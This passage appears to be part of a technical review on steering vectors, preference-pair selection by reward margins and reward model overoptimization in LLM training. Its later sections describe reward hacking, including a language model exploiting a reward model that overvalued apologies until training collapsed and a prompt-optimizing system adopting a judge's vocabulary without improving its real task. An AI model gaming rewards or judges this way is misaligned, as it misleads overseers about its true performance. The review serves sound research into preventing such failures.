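Braun also found that steering worked more reliably when the two groups of examples were better separated along the steering direction. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success. The results may differ because Bas and Novak measured only the raw difference between the groups' averages, while Braun also considered the spread within each group. Two averages can be far apart even when the groups overlap heavily, so a long steering vector doesn't indicate that steering will work.

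### Comparing directions at equal KL divergence

Strong enough steering can make even a meaningless direction look interpretable. If adding the direction makes the model write commas after every prompt, "promotes commas" accurately describes its effect. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare directions only at equal strength, which they define as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

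They adjust the coefficient for each feature until this divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value, and then have the model write up to eight new tokens for each of 30 prompts. A language model first describes what the feature seems to promote, based on separate prompts. A scoring model then estimates how probable that description is, given the text written with the intervention and the text written without it. The feature's score is the average of

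log P(description | steered text) − log P(description | normal text).

In Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored higher than random directions at equal divergence, and the gap was larger for stronger interventions. The random directions had no clear effect even in late layers. So at the strengths tested, stronger steering revealed meaning in the SAE features that random directions lacked. The method also found meaning in features that are hard to describe from their activating examples. One such feature had no simple pattern in its inputs but made the model write words related to reputation.

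Comparing directions at equal divergence is fairer, but they can still do different amounts of damage. One may change the topic of a sentence while another scrambles its grammar.

A comparison at equal α is even weaker evidence. As a control, Cao and colleagues built vectors from a model trained on secure code and applied them at α = 3 in the same layers as in their main test. None of the 313 answers were harmful, and all were coherent. This shows that steering at this α doesn't always cause harm. But they didn't scale the two sets of vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vectors may have changed the activations less.

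### Methods that limit the push

Adding the same αv everywhere also changes tokens that don't need steering. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that first check where each token's activation lies along the steering direction. A classifier trained on honest and dishonest examples sets a boundary, and both methods leave activations already on the honest side unchanged. One method moves the rest to a fixed target among the honest examples. The other reflects them across the boundary, so those farther from it move more.

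Suppose the boundary is at 0, the target is at 2, and three tokens are at −3, −0.2 and 2. Adding 5 to each puts them at 2, 4.8 and 7, so the token that was already on the honest side ends up farthest from the boundary. The target method puts all three at 2, and the reflection method puts them at 3, 0.2 and 2.

In Llama 3.3 70B, all three methods made answers more honest when a system prompt told the model to deceive, and all kept single answers reasonably coherent. But the fixed addition lowered scores on three tests of general ability even at its best settings, and caused the most repetition in long conversations. Reflection preserved ability best. The target method did nearly as well, except when it steered Llama toward honesty. It did worse there because many neutral tokens fell near or below the boundary, and the method moved them too.

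The two selective methods also worked in other settings. On MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie, the target method raised Llama's score from 54% to 81%, and reflection raised it to 76%. These tests didn't include the fixed addition, so they don't show how much of the gain came from limiting the push.

Another option is to train a better vector. Xu and colleagues trained one to favor the target answer while keeping both answers probable. On ten concepts in Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.85 out of 2 for the presence of the concept, compared with 1.16 for a simple difference of averages. Its combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was also higher, 1.65 versus 1.06.

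### Choosing a strength

Because no value of α carries over reliably from one setup to another, the usual approach is to sweep a range of values. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the model clearly breaks down, for example because a few tokens dominate or the answers no longer depend on the prompt. They then choose the lower strength that expresses the concept most within a fixed limit on lost quality. Herbster and colleagues similarly chose the setting with the strongest trait expression that kept at least 90% of the normal model's coherence. The sweep needs small steps, since in the experiment on Qwen3.5-27B the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 9% to 37% and then fell to 13% between strengths of 2 and 3.

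Coherence needs to be measured separately, on the kind of text the model will write, because *Steering at the Source* found that scores on standard tests of knowledge and fluency didn't predict when text would become incoherent. Side effects also need their own tests, including long conversations, where repetition can build up, and prompts unrelated to the target behavior. The best strength can differ between prompts, so the spread of results matters as well as the average.

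The same sweep should include several random directions, applied at the same layers and tokens and adjusted to produce the same KL divergence. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random vectors could weaken a model's refusals. A steering vector's supposed meaning can explain why a steered model complies with a harmful request only if the vector causes more compliance than random vectors that change the output by the same amount.

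## Large reward margins in preference data

Steering changes a model only while it runs, whereas training on preference pairs changes its weights. Developers often use the reward margin to decide which pairs to train on. Some keep the pairs with the widest margins because those labels seem the most reliable, while others keep the narrowest because they expect a model to learn more from close comparisons.

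### What a margin measures

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If m is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

| Margin m | People who prefer A | People who prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 88% | about 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 98.2% | about 1 in 56 |
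| 8 | 99.97% | about 1 in 3,000 |

A margin therefore predicts how many people would agree on the better response, not how much better it is. Suppose two recipes differ only by a spelling mistake. If 98% of people choose the correct version, the margin is about 4, although the difference is trivial. If one of two medical answers omits a dangerous drug interaction and only 60% of people choose the complete answer, the margin is about 0.4.

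Large margins are also hard to check. Telling a margin of 4 from one of 8 would take a few hundred judgments of the same pair, and many datasets have only one judgment per pair. Training can also inflate margins. The loss on a pair is −log P for the preferred response, and it falls from 0.018 at a margin of 4 to 0.0003 at a margin of 8. If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss without adding any information about the responses.

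### Explicit and implicit margins

A margin computed from a reward model's scores is called an explicit margin. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

DPO starts from the usual training goal, which is to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original, or reference, model. The constant β sets the price of moving away from that model. For a prompt x and response y, the best possible model π satisfies

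r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the implicit margin is

β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the recorded preferences more probable. For example, if training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit margin at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

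The implicit margin depends only on how the log-probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely. In an extreme case reported in *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β = 0.01 on 6,000 pairs with large margins. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell from about −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected ones fell from −600 to −4,600. The implicit margin grew by 0.01 × 3,000, or 30, which corresponds to a preference probability of almost 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. Yet the model sometimes wrote repeated or chaotic text, and its win rate on a standard chat benchmark dropped by more than ten points. A lower learning rate or a single pass through the data avoided the problem.

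### Opposite choices about the same pair

Earlier studies found that training on pairs with large explicit margins helps, and so does training on pairs with small implicit margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, use three pairs from a public dataset labeled by a reward model to show that these two selection rules can lead to opposite choices.

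The first prompt gives a passage describing Tabasco as a brand of hot sauce and asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The preferred response says no and explains why, while the rejected one is just "1", meaning yes. In the second pair, a user proposes a sentence game, and both responses agree to play and ask for the first sentence. The third prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called, based on a film plot, and requires "No answer" if the plot doesn't include the name. The plot doesn't include it, but the reward model gave the higher score to "Impis".

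| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabasco | 6.9 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Sentence game | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Zulu soldiers | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

(Huang and colleagues rescaled explicit rewards to match the range of the implicit ones, so these margins don't convert into Bradley–Terry probabilities.)

Someone who wants large explicit margins would keep the Tabasco pair and drop the sentence game. Someone who wants small implicit margins would do the reverse. Huang and colleagues argue that neither pair is worth much, because a fully trained model's implicit margin should equal the explicit one, and in both cases the two are already close in size. Their measure, alignment potential, is

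|explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

The Zulu pair shows why the measure uses absolute values. Subtracting the signed margins would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average on that version of the measure, and the mislabeled pair would look extremely useful. With absolute values it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. However, the measure also rejects pairs on which the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, which may be the most useful ones for training the language model. The researchers had GPT-4 judge 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs from each version, and it agreed with the labels more often when the ranking used absolute values.

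### Response length and the implicit margin

Before training, the language model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit margin under DPO is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore used the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO. This reward is proportional to the average log-probability per token and does not use a reference model.

This average can depend heavily on length. Suppose a model gives the first token of each of two answers a log-probability of −4, and every later token −0.2. A one-token answer then averages −4, while a 20-token answer averages (−4 − 19 × 0.2)/20, or −0.39, even though both answers were equally likely at the first token, where they diverge. In the Tabasco and Zulu pairs, the response with the much higher implicit reward was a full explanation and the other was a single word or digit. Part of those large implicit margins may therefore reflect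 length rather than correctness.

### Measured gains from alignment potential

Despite this weakness, the measure selected useful data. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on each measure's top 40% of pairs. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares their answers with those of another model. All three measures could improve on a random 40%, and alignment potential did best. Compared with random selection, it raised the two models' scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

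Alignment potential's advantage was less consistent when the models generated new prompts and responses. Llama started with 10,000 pairs and received another 10,000. With SimPO training, its Arena-Hard win rate was 34.6% with extra pairs chosen by alignment potential, 32.6% with pairs chosen by explicit margin, and 28.5% with ordinary extra pairs. With DPO, the figures were 35.4%, 31.4% and 35.0%, so choosing by explicit margin was worse than adding ordinary pairs. Alignment potential also needs tuning, since the researchers weighted the implicit margin differently for different datasets.

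### Evidence for large margins from several sources

Deng and colleagues argue for keeping large margins, provided that more than one source supports them. Their reasoning starts with errors in the scores behind the labels, which pull the learned rewards toward zero but reverse few labels where the margin is wide. Suppose the true margin is 2, and an error of +2 or −2, each equally likely, shifts it before the Bradley–Terry formula converts it to a probability. The average probability of the correct label is then (98.2% + 50%)/2, or 74%, which corresponds to a margin of only 1.05. With a true margin of 6 and the same error, the label is still correct 99% of the time.

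Selecting pairs with wide margins also favors those whose margins are overestimated by chance, as in the winner's curse. Deng and colleagues consider this a benefit because the overestimation offsets some of the shrinkage.

The explicit margins came from a public reward model. The implicit margins came from comparing a small language model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, with the same model before that training. Either margin is positive when it agrees with the dataset's label. The two were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative explicit one. Implicit margins from models with one and three billion parameters correlated strongly with each other, so a second model of the same kind would add little independent evidence.

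To combine the sources, the method turns each margin m into a probability on a straight-line scale,

p = (m − L) / (U − L),

after moving any margin below L up to L and any margin above U down to U. The combined probability for two sources is

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

With L = −2, as in the experiments, and U = 6, margins of 5 and −1 become 0.875 and 0.125, which combine to 0.5. Two margins of 3 become 0.625 each and combine to 0.74. Moderate support from both sources therefore ranks above strong support from one and opposition from the other.

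The cap at U keeps a few huge margins from distorting the scale. If the largest margin were 98 and U were set there, margins of 0 and 5 would become 0.02 and 0.07, which are nearly the same. With U = 6, they become 0.25 and 0.875. But any margin at or above U, however suspicious, gets a probability of 1, and the combined result is then also 1 unless the other source's margin is at or below L. This probably does little harm, because the researchers set U so high that usually fewer than 30 pairs exceed it. When they tested single sources, they removed pairs with extreme margins.

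The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on either the full dataset or 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback (general chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Highest explicit margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
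| Highest combined probability | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs chosen for large margins from a single source were sometimes no better than random pairs, and on the summaries, the pairs with the highest implicit margins were clearly worse. Combining the two sources was the only selection method that did well on all three tasks. Small differences in the table mean little because the first two tasks used 400 test prompts each and the researchers ran each experiment once. In a larger test on UltraFeedback with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the second source added almost nothing. The combination scored 19.5%, and the implicit margin alone scored 19.3%.

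During training, the loss on pairs with the most negative margins fell about as quickly as on pairs with large positive margins. A model can easily learn a bad preference, so wrong labels can do a lot of harm, and rapid learning is no evidence that a label is right.

These results contradict those of Huang and colleagues less directly than they seem to. Huang and colleagues compute implicit margins with the model they are about to train, so a large margin suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair. Deng and colleagues compute them with a separate small model that has seen a sample of the dataset's preferences, so a large positive margin suggests that the label fits the rest of the data. A pair can have a reliable label and still be new to the model, and neither study tests a selection rule that measures both properties.

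### Two good responses or two poor ones

A margin also doesn't measure how good the answers in a pair are. Scores of 9 and 8.5 give the same margin as scores of 2 and 1.5, but only the first pair shows the model a good answer.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, grouped prompts by the average and variance of their response scores. They put the highest-variance third of the prompts in one group and split the rest into high-average and low-average groups. For two responses, the variance is a quarter of the squared margin, so ranking prompts by variance is the same as ranking them by the size of the margin.

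After SimPO training on good UltraFeedback responses with similar scores, LLaMA-3-8B won 25.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. It won 5.2% when trained on poor responses with similar scores, 4.2% when trained on the high-variance group, and 17.5% when trained on the full dataset. The gap between the first two groups shows how much quality can matter when scores are close together. The high-variance result is harder to interpret because those responses may also have been worse on average, and variance doesn't measure whether the scores agree with the label.

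The advantage of good, similar responses also varied with the setup. With DPO, the same model scored 17.7% on them and 18.2% on the full dataset. Mistral-7B with DPO did slightly better on poor, similar responses (7.2%) than on good ones (6.7%). On a second dataset with human labels, the groups hardly differed.

This may help explain why Deng and colleagues found pairs with near-zero margins less useful than random pairs on UltraFeedback. Their near-zero group would have mixed pairs of similarly good responses with pairs of similarly poor ones.

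### An audit of open preference datasets

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score the response pairs in five widely used open datasets. In four of the datasets, the response labeled as preferred got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The scores matched the labels more often in the fifth, which consists of code with deliberately inserted bugs.

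The other 20% to 30% aren't all labeling errors. Some may be mistakes by the reward model, and some disagreement is normal on close pairs. If every true margin were 1, a single human label would favor the lower-scoring response 27% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. In one of the four datasets, HelpSteer, most margins were near zero. A label that contradicts a margin of 6 is much more suspicious than one that contradicts a margin of 0.5.

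Checking the direction of the margin worked better than requiring a large one. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, Djuhera and colleagues kept only pairs with margins above the 60th percentile, and average benchmark scores fell by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a Qwen model. When they kept every pair in which the preferred response had the higher reward, scores rose by 0.7 and 0.4 points. The first filter also discarded more data, which could account for part of the drop. On the five original datasets, filtering by direction alone didn't beat the best single dataset, but combining direction with prompt quality, reward and a balance of tasks did.

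In some of the audit's code pairs, both programs did the same thing and the preferred one only had extra comments. The margins for these pairs were small. That is reassuring for this reward model and this kind of superficial difference, but it doesn't rule out a preference for longer answers elsewhere. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference in length would produce a large margin if people consistently chose the longer response.

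### How to tell what a large margin means

A large explicit margin most likely indicates a clear pair when a scorer with different training data also scores the preferred response higher, even if by a smaller margin. If the second scorer gives the rejected response a much higher score, the pair may well be mislabeled and a person should read it. A reader could settle the Zulu example in under a minute.

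A developer can test whether a margin comes from a superficial difference by shortening the longer response without removing content, or giving both responses the same formatting, and then scoring them again. If the margin mostly disappears, most of it came from presentation. The same test is useful for implicit margins based on average log-probability, because that average can depend strongly on length.

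The model about to be trained has probably already learned a pair if it favors the right response by a wide margin after such a correction. Sampling several answers to the prompt is a more direct check. If the model nearly always answers as well as the preferred response, it has little left to learn from the pair, however reliable the label is.

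## The highest scores from a reward model

A preference dataset contains a fixed set of responses. But when developers use a reward model to improve a language model, they search for high scores among new responses that nobody has compared. The two standard ways of searching are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Two ways to search

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change, so the method can only return something the model would sometimes write without it. The KL divergence from the original model grows slowly with n, from 1.2 for n = 8 to 10 for n = 60,000.

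Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. After many updates, the model may often write responses that it rarely wrote before. With the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, the ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If β = 0.5 and one response scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 55 times what it was originally.

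Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank, so doubling every score wouldn't change which response it picks. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, so doubling the 2-point gap would raise the factor of 55 to about 3,000.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place to provide the gold reward. This gold model scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

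The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let R be the gain in gold score and d the square root of the KL divergence. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, the peak comes at a divergence of 6.25, which takes an n of about 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take an n of about 200 billion. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

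Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model made little difference to the overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

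Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. They look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. In that plot, reinforcement learning at first has a lower gold score for the same proxy score, but it reaches a higher peak gold score.

The researchers attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because optimization moves the responses out of the proxy's training distribution. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the search will favor answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

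A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by keeping the model close to its starting point, but it didn't improve gold scores at a given KL divergence in these experiments. Runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores at the same divergence than runs without one, but their gold scores were the same. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, which a developer could also achieve by stopping early. The researchers caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

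Performance can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. Models allowed to move far often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

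Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but Rafailov and colleagues got a similar error with a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula. The hump is therefore better established than its exact formula.

### How far up the scale the data reach

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a dataset records which response is better in each of M pairs. The largest possible gain in average true reward then grows roughly as

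√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the original model that the developer allows.

K limits the gain in average reward because high rewards are rare. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2, so a divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). With K = 8, roughly the divergence of best-of-n with n = 8,192, the maximum gain is 4 standard deviations.

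The number of comparisons, M, limits the score because the data contain no information about responses that were never compared, so the best estimate for each of those is the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and even perfect use of the data could only identify the best of them. For 300,000 comparisons, this gives a ceiling of about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. The real limit is lower, because comparing each response only once doesn't reveal which of the 600,000 is best. The same number of comparisons is enough to rank about 775 responses completely, and the best of 775 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

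The highest of many normal draws rises very slowly as the number of draws increases, so extra data raise the ceiling slowly. A thousand times as many comparisons would raise it only from 5.2 to 6.4 standard deviations. The ceiling is lower if only some of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. If 1% are relevant, 300,000 comparisons give a ceiling of 4.2 standard deviations.

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. That logarithm is about 13 if all 600,000 responses are relevant and about 9 if 1% are. A smaller budget leaves some of the possible gain unused, while a larger one means the search can reach scores that the data can't support.

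The theory doesn't by itself predict a decline in gold reward. An ideal proxy would give every uncompared response the average score, so further optimization would stop helping but do no harm. A neural network instead scores each response individually, based on whatever patterns it learned. A score that the data doesn't determine is an extrapolation, and the gold reward falls when extrapolation gives bad responses high scores.

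Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. The table shows, for the smallest proxy, how much of the variation in this peak each of four simple formulas explained.

| Growth of the peak gold reward | Variation explained |
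|---|---|
| √log M | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong, but for this proxy the data can't separate √log M from log M. With noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The results were similar when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fits were slightly worse. They were also similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the reweighting by exp(score/β) described above.

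The fits had a free starting value as well as a free slope, so they support the shape of the curve but not strict proportionality. The researchers measured the gains on 128 prompts that were not in the training data, so the proxies had to generalize from the compared responses to new ones. The simplified model doesn't include this generalization, because a comparison in it gives no information about any other response. The formula may therefore be right for reasons that the model leaves out.

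### Five possible outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model has only five possible outputs.

| Output | Original probability | True reward | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy's scores are nearly right for a, b and c, which make up 96% of the model's outputs, but far too high for d and e. The proxy would still look excellent in an ordinary accuracy test, because it gives the better output a higher score in 94% of random pairs of different outputs.

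Best-of-n returns c when at least one sample is c and none scores higher. All n samples are a, b or c with probability 0.96ⁿ, and all are a or b with probability 0.80ⁿ, so the probability of returning c is 0.96ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ. For n = 8 that is 0.721 − 0.168, or 55%. The same reasoning gives the other entries.

| n | Returns c | Returns d | Returns e | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
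| 1 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 28% | 7% | 1% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 7% | 65% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | under 0.1% | 28% | 72% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to n = 8, the search mostly replaces the useless output a with b and c, and the true reward more than doubles. Above n = 8, it replaces c with d and then d with e. The proxy score rises throughout. Between n = 8 and n = 64, it rises by 0.15 while the true reward falls by almost half. As in the toy calculation at the beginning of the report, a rare kind of error is harmless until the search is large enough to find it regularly.

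Reweighting the outputs by exp(score/β) gives a similar curve. As β falls toward 0.05, the true reward rises to a peak of about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. By then the KL penalty is too weak to outweigh the errors.

The true reward rises at first only because the overrated outputs are rare. Wahi also tries a proxy that gives its highest score, 0.90, to the useless output *a*, which makes up half of what the model writes. The true reward then falls immediately, from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2, and approaches zero as n grows. A model that writes only this output has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original, so even a tight limit on the divergence would not rule it out. Staying close to the original model therefore does little to prevent harm from errors on common outputs, although it helps with errors on rare ones.

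### Heavy and light tails

With only five outputs, the search eventually reaches the highest score. Real language models can write an enormous number of responses, so it matters what happens as the score keeps increasing. Kwa and colleagues answer this question for a score U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the true utility V.

One theorem covers heavy-tailed error. If the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of the error X, the average V among responses with U above a threshold t approaches its original average as t goes to infinity. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart. A second theorem covers error whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. In that case, if V has no upper limit, its average among the selected responses goes to infinity with t.

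The difference comes from how a very high score is most likely to arise. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A score of 20 could come from an error of 20 or more, which has probability 1 in 8,000. If V contributed 4 of the 20 points, an error of 16 would be enough, and that is about twice as likely. But V is 4 or more in only about 1 in 32,000 cases, so a score of 20 is much more likely to come from a large error and an ordinary V. If the error is also standard normal, an error of 16 is more than 10³¹ times as likely as one of 20, so high scores nearly always come with a high V.

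| Responses selected | Average V, heavy-tailed error | Average V, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Score of at least 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Score of at least 10 | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| Score of at least 20 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Score of at least 100 | 0.03 | 50 |

With the heavy-tailed error in this table, selection helps at moderate scores, but the benefit disappears at higher ones. You could not predict this from the error's typical size, because its standard deviation is 0.87, smaller than the normal error's 1.

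The paper also proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. For example, suppose one response in a million scores above 10,000. A model that writes such responses one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 10 points of average reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. The gain in true utility can be close to zero, since 99.9% of its responses come from the same distribution as before. This can't happen with a light-tailed reward, because a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in average reward. If the error is also independent of V, weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility grow without limit.

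The theorems for heavy tails show that such a model exists, but training might not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both grow, which could still allow real improvement.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then used an optimization method to search for token sequences with very high scores, but the best one was so improbable that exploiting it would be inefficient. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13, more than best-of-n sampling with n of one million, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search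 might find worse cases.

Light tails don't guarantee that high scores are safe, because the second theorem also requires the error to be independent of the true utility. Kwa and colleagues prefer to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured by a dependence between the two, since light-tailed, independent error would have prevented it. They also mention the alternative that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. The five-output example shows how dependence can make high scores unsafe even without a heavy tail. None of its errors is larger than 0.90, but the large positive ones all fall on mediocre or bad outputs.

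### The same ranking with a heavier tail

If reward models are normally light-tailed, testing the theory directly requires creating a heavy tail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, did this by raising the size of each reward to a power and keeping its sign. With a power of 8, rewards of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 become 0.004, 1, 256 and 6,561. The ranking of responses stays the same, so best-of-n would make the same choices as before. But reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards, so the few highest now have far more influence on it.

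The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small proxy reward model, using a KL penalty, and judged the results with a stronger "gold" reward model not used in training. They compared the original rewards with rewards raised to the powers of 6, 8 and 10. With the raised rewards, the proxy score generally kept rising as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. The two scores diverged more clearly at higher powers. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, instead of raising them to a power, produced the same pattern.

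Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the few extreme rewards, which can dominate an update and abruptly change narrow parts of the model's behavior. The KL penalty averages over all of the model's behavior, so these changes barely increase it. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of individual responses more heavily, made the gold score level off instead of collapsing.

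The researchers point out that the original proxy looked light-tailed, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models have this problem. But it shows that two reward models with identical rankings, and so identical accuracy on preference pairs, can lead to very different results in training. The size of the stretched rewards relative to the penalty may also have contributed, since the penalty's weight stayed the same for all powers.

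### A reward model that liked apologies

The overrated responses can be ordinary. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the language model learned to exploit this and kept doing so until training collapsed. The paper gives no figures for this case, so it is unclear how much the reward model overvalued apologies or how quickly training collapsed.

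A reward model could plausibly overvalue apologies, because a good response to a complaint or a correction may well include one. If the preference data contain many such cases, the model can learn that apologies are good without learning when they are appropriate. This mistake might barely reduce its accuracy on ordinary responses. It does more harm in reinforcement learning, because adding an apology is easy and raises the score on any prompt.

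The responses that exploited the reward model also differed from normal ones in the language model's activations. The researchers sorted responses to 100 prompts by hand and compared their final-layer activations. The average similarity was 0.75 between two normal responses, 0.67 between two exploitative ones, and 0.45 between a normal and an exploitative one. This comparison covered exploitation in general, not just apologies. It suggests that the highest-scoring responses late in training can be a different kind of response rather than better versions of the earlier ones.

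Wahi reports a milder case from a system that improves its prompts automatically, using another language model as the judge. One change to a prompt made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then approved the reasoning in 80.0% of answers, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual task, stayed the same.

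## Reward designs that distrust extreme scores

A developer who finds that a reward model scores apologies too highly can retrain it, but other errors will remain. Several research groups have therefore changed how they build or use rewards so that errors in the highest scores do less harm.

### Putting the best responses in the right order

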